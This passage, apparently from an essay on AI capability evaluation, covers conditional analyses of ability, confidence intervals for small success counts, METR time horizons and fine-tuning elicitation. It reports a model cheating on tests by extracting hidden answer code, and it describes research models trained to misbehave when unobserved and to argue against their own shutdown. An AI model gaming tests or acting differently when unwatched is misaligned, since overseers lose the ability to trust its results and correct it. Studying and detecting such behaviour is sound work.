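A better explanation for the answer to the second prompt is that the model is repeating the number it was told to give. An evaluator can check this by putting a different number in the instruction and seeing whether the answer changes to match. With the third prompt, the model picked 57 by luck. An attempt does not have to be correct, so a model that regularly answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34 is attempting to add and failing.

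To evaluate a model this way, testers ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that aren't attempts, and measure how often the rest succeed. This rate can be much higher than the success rate across all requests. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests and gets 36 of the other 40 right, it succeeds on 36% of requests but 90% of attempts. A customer cares mostly about the 36%, but someone worried about misuse has reason to look at the 90%, because a better prompt might overcome the refusals. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, and suggest also reporting how often it makes an attempt.

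The test has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so evaluators have almost no irrelevant details to vary. It can also be hard to judge how far a question must differ from the training data before memory stops helping. And two different processes might produce the same behaviour in every test, in which case evaluators may have to look inside the model.

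The SM-3 hits would probably pass this kind of test. The kill vehicle steers itself into its target, so coincidence is a poor explanation for either hit. The more serious doubt is about how unusual the conditions were. The conditional analysis is less helpful with this doubt because, like the orthodox analysis, it requires only that suitable conditions exist. Those conditions may be rare or expensive, or only the developer may be able to arrange them. A system can therefore have a generic ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense without having what a buyer would recognise as a standing capability.

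### New models and particular jobs

Two further parts of their account narrow that gap. The first concerns scaffolding, which for them includes the harness. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if evaluators keep a piece of scaffolding the same in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. When the scaffolding is especially complex, for instance when it chains many calls to a model together, they would treat the result as a new model. A success then belongs to the combination, as with the lorry that gains a third axle. They do not say how complex the scaffolding must be, so two evaluators could follow the rule and still disagree about whether the original model or the combination succeeded.

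The other part is deployment-specific ability, which is the ability to do a task in the setting where people will use the system. Kevin, with his memorised vases, might work for an auctioneer who only shows him those vases. He does that job perfectly well, even though he cannot detect Ming forgeries in general. Similarly, a model that has memorised its answers has a deployment-specific ability if users never ask it a new question. To test for this ability, testers need questions like the ones users will ask. They also have to say which background conditions are fixed and which can vary. On a commercial chat website, for example, users can usually change the prompt while the company controls everything else.

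An ability can also be present in general and absent in a particular deployment. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together cannot produce such outputs, but the model keeps its generic ability to produce them. So a company could truthfully say that its product cannot do something that the model inside it can do.

### The old objections

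The idea that ability depends on what would happen if somebody tried goes back at least to the early twentieth century. In its simplest form, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's version, with the word "reliably" added, as its definition for AI. Philosophers have attacked the simple form for decades, so it matters whether the new version has the same faults.

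In J. L. Austin's example, a good golfer tries to hole a short putt and misses. It is therefore false that she would have holed it if she had tried, yet she surely had the ability. One reply is that she lacked only the specific ability to hole that putt at that moment. Another is to judge ability by the rate of success instead of a single attempt. The philosopher Romy Jaster, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Harding and Sharadin's definition uses the word "reliably" for the same purpose. By the same reasoning, one lucky putt does not prove that a beginner has the ability.

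Keith Lehrer's 1968 example is more troublesome. Somebody offers him a bowl of red sweets, and he has such a horror of them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, that he cannot touch one. The horror prevents him from choosing to take one, so it may still be true that he would take one if he chose to. The simple analysis credits him with an ability he seems to lack.

Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case in AI, in which developers have trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt can make it try to produce hate speech. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but they are inclined to say that the training removed the ability. To solve this problem, they turn to *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016), which holds that a person can do something if some action is practically available to him and trying that action would bring the thing about. No action available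 to Lehrer would end with a red sweet in his hand.

The encyclopedia's objection is that calling an action "practically available" is itself a claim about ability, which Mandelkern and colleagues do not explain in simpler terms. For language models, Harding and Sharadin propose a version that can be measured, in which an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to it. But that likelihood depends on the prompt, so an action that is unavailable with an ordinary user's prompt may be available with a cleverer one. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is difficult to know that a real model is in Lehrer's position.

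Two other objections were first made about objects such as fragile glasses. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, in this case to break when struck. In 1994, C. B. Martin described dispositions that change just before they would take effect, which philosophers call "finkish". An example is a glass that is fragile now but would turn to steel just before anything hit it. Other dispositions are "masked", which means that they remain but something blocks their effect. A glass stuffed with packing foam is still fragile but, like the first glass, would not break if struck.

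Schrenk (2010) explains in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that Martin showed the simple conditional is neither necessary nor sufficient for a disposition. Both failures could easily occur in AI. An online service might switch to a weaker model whenever a request looks dangerous. Anyone who tests the usual model through this service would conclude that it lacks dangerous abilities, because the test triggers the switch. Another service might quietly pass its hardest questions to a stronger model, and a tester would then credit the usual model with answers it could not have produced.

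David Lewis revised the conditional analysis to deal with finkish cases. Schlosser argues in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that the revision fails for masks, and proposes a fix. The new dispositionalists analyse abilities directly as dispositions. On Michael Fara's version, someone has an ability if she is disposed to succeed when she tries, and a mask such as packing foam does not remove a disposition. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that some of the old problems return for this approach. Randolph Clarke objects that if something outside my control would stop me whenever I tried to do something, then in one ordinary sense I am unable to do it, whatever dispositions I have.

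Harding and Sharadin treat the perfect filter as a mask, and the distinction between generic and deployment-specific abilities answers Clarke's complaint reasonably well. The model has the ability, but a person who can reach the model only through the filter cannot use that ability. In practice, it matters whether somebody can remove the filter. Lehrer's case remains awkward, but it concerns systems that never try. If a demonstration succeeded by more than coincidence, it has already shown that the system does try in those conditions.

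### Capability as a curve

The accounts so far aim at a yes or a no. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, also treat capabilities as dispositions, but they want evaluators to measure them by degrees, as engineers measure fragility by finding the force at which an object breaks. They write the quantity to measure as

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer to an arithmetic problem. π stands for the properties of the situation that might affect that behaviour, and θ stands for the hidden properties of the system. The expression is the probability of the behaviour, given that situation and that system. To measure a capability, evaluators keep the system fixed, change the situation step by step, and record how the probability changes.

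For arithmetic, they suggest varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the problem requires. Plotting performance against one of these gives a curve, or a surface if several vary at once. Performance might fall gradually as the numbers get longer, or drop suddenly after the fifth step. Evaluators have to define difficulty before they see any results, so that they don't just label whatever the model got wrong as difficult.

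The situation also includes incentives, such as a sympathetic reason for a request or signs that somebody is watching. Voudouris and colleagues use "capability" for how behaviour depends on the demands of a task, and "propensity" for how it depends on incentives. If a model gives dangerous instructions only when the user sounds desperate, its behaviour is evidence about its propensities and also shows that it can give those instructions.

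They are scornful of single scores. Suppose somebody with no theory of heat dips eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, in a cup of tea. Five of them react, and he announces that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The figure tends to rise with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which indicators he happened to have. They think a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark is not much better.

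Their criticism of one-off successes is mainly about elicitation, in the sense of using carefully chosen prompts to provoke a model into risky behaviour. They write that this produces "snapshots or anecdotes of behaviour" because it samples very few of the possible situations. Testers cannot tell whether the model would behave that way only under contrived pressure or across many ordinary situations. The argument is chiefly about propensities, but it applies equally to an unusual demonstration of capability. Until somebody varies the conditions, a single success is consistent with many different patterns of performance across them.

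A single test under well-chosen conditions can still be informative. If the chance of success falls steadily as a task gets harder, a success at a hard setting is evidence about all the easier ones, but a success at an easy setting is little evidence about the harder ones. The 2020 intercept was at a hard setting for tracking error and an easy one for decoys, so it supports a claim about interceptions with better tracking data but not one about interceptions with decoys. This reasoning depends on knowing which conditions are harder, which is reasonably clear for missiles.

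It is often unclear what makes a task hard for an AI system. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of this for language models, and they call developing one the central challenge for their approach. Without such a theory, an evaluator may vary many features of a task and miss the one that matters. They would also like to use harmless tasks to estimate abilities that are too dangerous to test directly, which works only if the harmless and dangerous tasks are difficult for the same reasons. Even so, the curve seems a better guide to an odd success than the conditional analysis, because an evaluator can use it to estimate roughly how far an ability extends and then test that estimate.

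Engineers who improve models have reached a similar definition. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items that share similar conditions, so a single result cannot count as a capability.

### Which tasks the claim covers

A curve also needs a range of tasks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define a capability relative to a task family, the whole set of tasks about which the claim speaks. Each task comes with a way of drawing test items and a way of judging the response. For a model f and a task t they define the risk, μₜ(f), as the average loss the judge would record over many tries, for instance the share of wrong answers. A capability is then any summary of how the model responds across the whole family T. One such summary is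 the list of all the risks, and another is the worst of them:

C_T(f) = supₜ μₜ(f), with t ranging over T

("sup" means, roughly, the largest value).

Whether a system counts as able to do something can depend on how its errors are summarized. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A model that adds all of them correctly except one, which it always gets wrong, has an average error of about 0.01% but a worst-case error of 100%. Somebody who wants help with a shopping bill would say that the model can add, but an engineer who needs every answer to be right would disagree. The engineer might never find the faulty pair, since Wu and colleagues also prove that for some families of this kind no practical number of outside tests can certify perfect performance.

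People who argue about a demonstration often have different families of cases in mind. Nicholas Johnson, who called the SM-3 inadequate as an anti-satellite weapon, presumably meant satellites in general, while those who thought the ability had been proven meant satellites like the one it hit. If both sides had said which satellites they meant, much of the disagreement would have disappeared.

### What a complete claim contains

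Put together, these accounts suggest that a capability claim should name the system, the task family, the conditions and the reliability. It should also say who supplies the conditions. The two missile firings show how much a bare "can" leaves out:

| Part of the claim | Satellite, 2008 | Mock ICBM, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| System | A modified SM-3 and Aegis ship, with outside tracking | An SM-3 Block IIA and an Aegis ship with updated software, plus satellites and remote sensors |
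| Task family | Large objects in very low, predictable orbits | Simple ICBMs without decoys |
| Conditions | Weeks of preparation and a free choice of moment | A well-placed ship and a planned test |
| Reliability | One hit in one attempt, after 13 hits in 15 attempts at missiles | One hit in one attempt |
| Who supplies the conditions | Mostly the attacker | The tester in 2020, but partly the enemy in a war |

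Defining the system needs particular care in AI. Voudouris and colleagues point out that "the model" may mean the bare weights, the model with its instructions and filters, or a whole product with search tools attached, and each has different dispositions. Similarly, a fragile glass is still fragile inside a protective box, but dropping the box tests the glass and box together.

The last row of the table is the easiest to forget, because the conditions for a successful test are already in place when the audience arrives. Whether they will be in place next time depends on who has to provide them, which in AI is often the user. Voudouris and colleagues discuss tests in which a group of people uses an AI system to attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer. They argue that the outcome depends on the AI system but even more on the people, including how many there are and what they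 know about getting round refusals. Harding and Sharadin likewise separate the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can do so with its help. If an expert spent a week finding the right prompt, the success shows what such an expert can do with the model. A novice could probably not repeat it unless the expert published the prompt.

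## How many successes does a capability claim need?

Each of the two missile firings was one hit in one attempt. One hit may be enough to support the claim that a system can succeed at all, but it takes dozens of attempts to support the claim that it succeeds nine times in ten, and hundreds to support the claim that it practically never succeeds.

### Reading a small count

Suppose a system has a fixed chance of success at a task, p, and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. An observer can't see p directly, but can count k successes in n attempts and ask which values of p fit that record. The usual answer is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

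The exact binomial method starts from the chance of getting exactly k successes:

P(k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which the chance of k or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. With one success in one attempt, the lower end is 2.5%, because the chance of that success is p. The upper end is 100%, because a perfect system would also have succeeded.

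| Result | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5 to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| 13 of 15 | 60 to 98% |

A single success rules out only success rates very close to zero. Ten attempts give a better but still crude estimate. If two models both succeed 45% of the time, their scores over ten attempts will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so 6 successes against 3 does not show that one model is twice as good as the other. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval narrows to roughly 50 to 70%.

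The last row is the Aegis record against ballistic missiles before the satellite shot. The method assumes the same chance of success every time, which is doubtful for a programme whose engineers fix faults between tests and change the tests. It also uses only the count, so the interval for the single satellite shot does not reflect the SM-3's earlier hits on harder targets.

Buyers mostly care about the lower end of the range of plausible success rates. If every attempt has succeeded, they can calculate it quickly, because a system with success rate p succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. Someone who accepts a 5% risk of being misled by luck needs enough consecutive successes to bring pⁿ below 5%.

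| Claim | Successes needed in a row |
|---|---|
| Works more than 50% of the time | 5 |
| More than 80% | 14 |
| More than 90% | 29 |
| More than 99% | 299 |

One failure is expensive. A claim of more than 90% then needs 45 successes in 46 attempts.

### The attempts nobody mentions

None of these calculations works without n, which is often missing from a demonstration. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

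1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. If its maker films that success and shows nothing else, viewers will think the system succeeded in 1 of 1 tries, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 100% for its success rate. The full record might be 1 of 20, which gives an interval of about 0.1 to 25%.

Successes can be overreported without anyone being dishonest. Twenty research groups might each try something once, and only the group that succeeds has an exciting result to report. A report of a demonstration should therefore say how many attempts were made, including trial runs with other prompts or settings and, as far as possible, other people's failures.

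Announcing an attempt beforehand is a good guard against unreported failures. The Pentagon told the public in advance that it would try to shoot down a satellite, so a miss would have been public too, and nobody has to wonder whether the hit followed earlier misses that went unreported.

Another remedy is to count only the questions a system answers correctly on every attempt, so that one lucky answer cannot raise the score. OpenAI said that its model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model's average score on a single attempt must have been between 62.5%, if it never solved the other questions, and 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. Somebody who will ask each question once and trust the answer would benefit from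 knowing this average as well as the five-attempt score.

### One task many times, or many tasks once

Even an honest count can mislead if all the attempts were at the same task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs each of its software tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

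Someone who happened to pick a task from the solved third could run it a hundred times, see a hundred successes, and conclude that the agent was at least 97% reliable. That estimate would be accurate for the chosen task but far too high for tasks of similar length in general.

Suppose the agent solves the tasks in the mixed third half the time, so its overall success rate is 50%. An evaluator who picks ten tasks at random and runs each once will get an estimate with a standard error, or typical error, of about 16 percentage points. Running each of the ten tasks six times reduces this only to about 13 points, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks. Spending the same 60 runs on 60 different tasks reduces it to about 6 points.

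For a claim about a task family, the number of different tasks usually matters more than the number of runs, so a report should give both. Fifty-four successes in 60 runs is much weaker evidence for such a claim if the runs covered only three tasks. Repeated runs are still useful to a customer who has only one task.

### When nothing succeeds

Evaluators often want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, and their evidence is a string of failures. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. For small p, the answer is close to

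p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 50 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 6%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 tries, or 299 by the exact formula, without a single success. One success raises the requirement to 473.

The same number appeared in the table of unbroken successes, because the calculation is the same whether we want to show that a system fails or works more than 99% of the time.

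Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* Evaluators choose a safety threshold p₀, run n independent trials, and ask whether k successes are few enough to conclude that the true success rate is below p₀. The two researchers applied the test to published data and found that several widely cited reports of an absent capability were statistically underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them.

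Power here is the chance that a test will support a conclusion when the conclusion is true. A test with 50 trials has no power to show that a success rate is below 1%, because even 50 failures would not be enough evidence. A test with 299 trials can show it, but only if the model never succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average is well below the 1% threshold, but it still has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing the test.

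Testing for several dangerous capabilities at once raises the requirement again. If evaluators check ten capabilities and want at most a 5% risk of wrongly clearing any of them, the simplest correction (named after Bonferroni) allows a risk of only 0.5% for each. Ruling out a 1% rate then takes 528 failures per capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, in which evaluators check the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is clear enough. This test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

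Comparing two models' rates of harmful answers takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a new version halves that rate. The chance of detecting the improvement ranged from 15% with a set of 250 prompts to 59% with a set of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take nearly 3,700 prompts for each model. Several of the sets are large enough to show that one model's rate is below 1%. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 400 prompts of HarmBench, the rule of three puts its rate below 0.75% for prompts of that kind.

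*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no evaluation, however thorough, can set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. This is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's limit, which applies to the success rate under the conditions of the test. Three hundred failures with one prompt and one set of tools are good evidence about that prompt and those tools, but another three hundred of the same kind would add little evidence about what a different prompt might bring out.

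A report that no attempts succeeded is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In November 2026 METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Zero useful designs out of 10 would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, while zero out of 100 would be compatible with a rate only as high as about 3%.

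### What passes as a success

Evaluators must decide what qualifies as a success before they can count successes. This decision can matter more than the statistics, as METR found when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

A time horizon is a measure of how hard a task a model can handle, with difficulty expressed as the time a human expert would need. METR runs a model on more than a hundred tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

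ln(p / (1 − p)) = b (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the model's. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

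GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Its estimate depended on how it treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
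|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first method put the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. By the last method, the model could handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

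Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, since a model that copies the answer is not attempting the programming task. But it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as failures probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with programming when it Instead found a flaw in the test. Somebody worried about models breaking out of restrictions might reasonably count the same runs as successes at doing that.

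METR said it did not consider any of the three figures "a robust measurement". It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Besides cheating, a shortage of tasks can also make intervals wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contain few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the use of only 14 tasks in an important range of task lengths, where one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A model that solves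 7 of 14 tasks has a success rate somewhere between 23 and 77%.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

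METR has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should ease the shortage at the top of the range, though their lengths are again partly estimates.

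Testing models on more tasks of the same kind would not show how well they do other work. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's figures greatly overstate performance on real research. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of 4 hours. Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate an 80% horizon on internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and a company's own experts finish familiar work much faster than the outsiders whose times METR used. Naam accepts that this could explain a tenfold gap, but not the full difference. METR itself says that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

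### When one success is enough

One success is enough when the claim is only that something is possible, such as that the SM-3 Block IIA can intercept an ICBM-class target. One success can also be enough when its product lasts. If a program finds a correct proof after a thousand failures, the theorem is proved and the program doesn't need to find the proof again.

The success has to be genuine, which is harder to ensure when real successes are rare. If a model truly succeeds in one attempt in a thousand and the grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, about ten of every eleven passes will be mistakes. When a claim rests on one success, somebody has to examine that success closely, as analysts did when they tracked the satellite's debris.

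One success may also be enough when a single success causes the harm. An attacker who succeeds 5% of the time has a better than even chance of getting in within 14 tries, and a 95% chance within 59. The difference between 3 successes in 10 and 6 in 10 therefore hardly matters to a defender. At a true rate of 30%, the attacker has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval for 3 in 10, the chance is about even.

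These figures assume that the attacker can retry unnoticed and that the tries are independent. Retrying doesn't help against a network that the model can never break into, just as it didn't help on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 never solved. But an attacker who doesn't mind which network he breaks into can move on to another.

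## Does changing a model reveal an ability or add one?

However many attempts evaluators count, their results describe only the system they tested. In AI, that system is often a model that somebody fine-tuned shortly before the test, and a reader may care more about the model before fine-tuning. Anybody can see whether the lorry's owner fitted stiffer springs or a third axle. But fine-tuning slightly changes a great many numbers in the model, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether it revealed an ability or added one.

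Suppose a model answers 25% of a set of immunology questions correctly, and 90% after an afternoon of fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had, the first score understated what the model could do, and anyone with a copy of the weights could get the same result in an afternoon. This is why some testers fine-tune models themselves, as an attacker would. If the fine-tuning taught the model the ability, the improvement came from the training data, and someone without those data won't be able to raise the score much.

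Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy alone cannot show whether training revealed a hidden ability or added a missing one, because both cases can produce the same low score before training and the same high score after it. They look instead at how much information the training had to supply.

### Fifty answers and ten thousand questions

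Suppose the immunology questions each have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the evaluator fine-tuned the model on fifty of them labeled with the correct letters. The 90% is the model's score on 10,000 other questions.

Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits of information, so the fifty letters carry at most 100 bits. A full answer key to the other questions takes 20,000 bits. The model got a tenth of them wrong, but even a key with that many errors needs about 13,700 bits. The best possible 100-bit key would be right about 30% of the time. The fine-tuning therefore cannot have stored the answers in the model. The model must have worked them out from the questions, with the help of something it already had.

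This calculation counts only the letters. If the evaluator had trained the model on fifty page-long worked solutions, they could have contained a fair amount of immunology.

A sceptic can object that a short rule takes few bits to teach, since 100 bits are enough to single out one rule from 2¹⁰⁰. For example, the correct option may usually be the longest one. Fifty examples are plenty to teach a model to pick the longest option, and it could then score 90% without knowing any immunology.

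But a rule is short only for a learner that already has the concepts in it. The brief instruction "Choose what a good immunologist would choose" is useless to a model that knows no immunology. When a few bits produce a large improvement on new questions, most of the improvement comes from an ability the model already had. In the sceptic's example, that ability is comparing lengths. The evaluator can therefore conclude from the bit count that the model had a relevant ability, but still has to check that it was knowledge of immunology, for instance by rewriting the options to equal length.

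Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and supplied no correct answers. Their method searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. For example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be marked true. The search starts from about eight random labels, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels. They tried this with Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, on two tasks: judging whether solutions to school maths problems were correct, and judging whether claims about common misconceptions were true. Before fine-tuning, the models often did no better than guessing on these tasks. Training on the model's own labels worked as well as training on the correct ones.

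The researchers thought this result was too good to be true, so they removed the correct labels from the data file and ran the search again. One of them also replicated the result with separate code on a different model. This is a very clear case of elicitation, since the only outside help was a consistency rule and a description of the task.

They also built a task on which the method had to fail. They decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, but asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance, because the model had no way to know this arbitrary preference. Someone would have to teach it, probably with only a handful of examples, so the fact that a little training is enough doesn't prove that the training revealed an existing ability. In this case, though, the examples would teach the model what the questioner wanted,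 and it could presumably already find the word "sun".

### A measure of what training puts in

Counting the letters gives an upper limit on what the data could have taught. Donoway and colleagues want to measure how much the model actually took from the data. Their quantity is excess description length (EDL), which they define for a model that trains on n labelled examples in turn:

EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n · L

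Here pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label yᵢ for the input xᵢ, after training on the examples before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the label's surprisal, in bits. A label given a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and one given a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of two bits. L is the finished model's average surprisal on new examples. The sum is the total surprisal on the first pass through the training data, and n · L is the total the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference is the information the model absorbed from the training data that helps with new examples.

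If the labels are random, the model's loss on new labels is the same at the end of training as at the start. EDL is then about zero however long training lasts, even if the model has memorised every example.

One of the paper's toy cases illustrates elicitation. A model can apply any of eight rules but has no information about which one the questioner has in mind, and each rule gives a different answer to a given question. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, so its surprise on the first example is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. That example identifies the rule, and surprise then falls to zero. EDL is therefore 3 − 1 × 0 = 3 bits, yet the model's surprise is 3 bits lower on every later question. Further examples add nothing to the EDL, so the EDL per example falls from 3 bits with one example to 1.5 with two and 1 with three.

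To see how teaching differs, suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated facts. The model has to see each fact once to learn it, and knowing a fact saves three bits whenever it comes up. The examples arrive at random, so some facts repeat before others appear at all. Donoway and colleagues' formula for this case gives the following figures.

| Training examples | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
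|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 180 | 161 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 288 | 0.58 |

After ten examples, most of the facts the model sees are still new to it, so training has improved it little. EDL per example peaks when the model has seen most of the facts, then falls as the examples become repetitive. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect EDL per example to fall from the start when training elicits an ability, and to rise for a while when training teaches one. They also expect total EDL to be small relative to the improvement when training elicits an ability, and large when it teaches one.

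They preview results from a companion paper in which this pattern held for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. They also tried to cause the difference by teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication, beforehand. A later task that used the skill then switched from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and needed 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to tasks that include reading comprehension and science questions, and reports that one example was in many cases enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

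The multiplication experiment also shows that whether a model "had it all along" depends on when you start counting. The skill was latent in this model only because someone had taught the model that skill a little earlier.

EDL has limits as a test. It depends on the training method, so two laboratories can get different values from the same model and data. It counts any improvement in prediction, so a model that learns to pick the longest answer option scores as well as one that learns immunology. Learning the required answer format can also produce an early burst of improvement unrelated to the ability, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself.

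### How small a change is enough?

Researchers can also limit how much of the model training may alter, instead of limiting the data. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), which Donoway also led, measures how much a model's performance improves when all its parameters are fine-tuned. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters produced up to half of this improvement. Reaching 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model with billions. The share of the improvement achieved followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This pattern held across model families, sizes and kinds of task.

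The smaller figure is more informative. Even if each parameter holds 32 bits, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, enough to store the answers to 1,600 four-choice questions. Ten thousand parameters could hold the whole key to the immunology test, so storage limits alone can't rule out that the parameters behind the 95% figure stored the answers. Donoway and colleagues note that parameters rarely come near the 32-bit limit in practice.

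Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this idea with controls. They looked for hidden behaviours, which a model is plainly capable of but shows only in particular circumstances, so their results bear on abilities only by analogy. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to misbehave when the instructions implied that nobody was reviewing the output. One version left out obvious dangers, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a twin that always behaved well. Ten standard methods of provoking bad behaviour, each with 100 responses per model, failed to distinguish the misbehaving models from their twins.

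The researchers then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, varying the fraction of randomly chosen parameters that could change. For most of the behaviours, the models with the hidden habit differed most clearly from their twins when 3 to 10% of the parameters could change, learning the behaviour much more readily. No model learned anything when too few parameters could change, and the twins largely caught up when all of them could.

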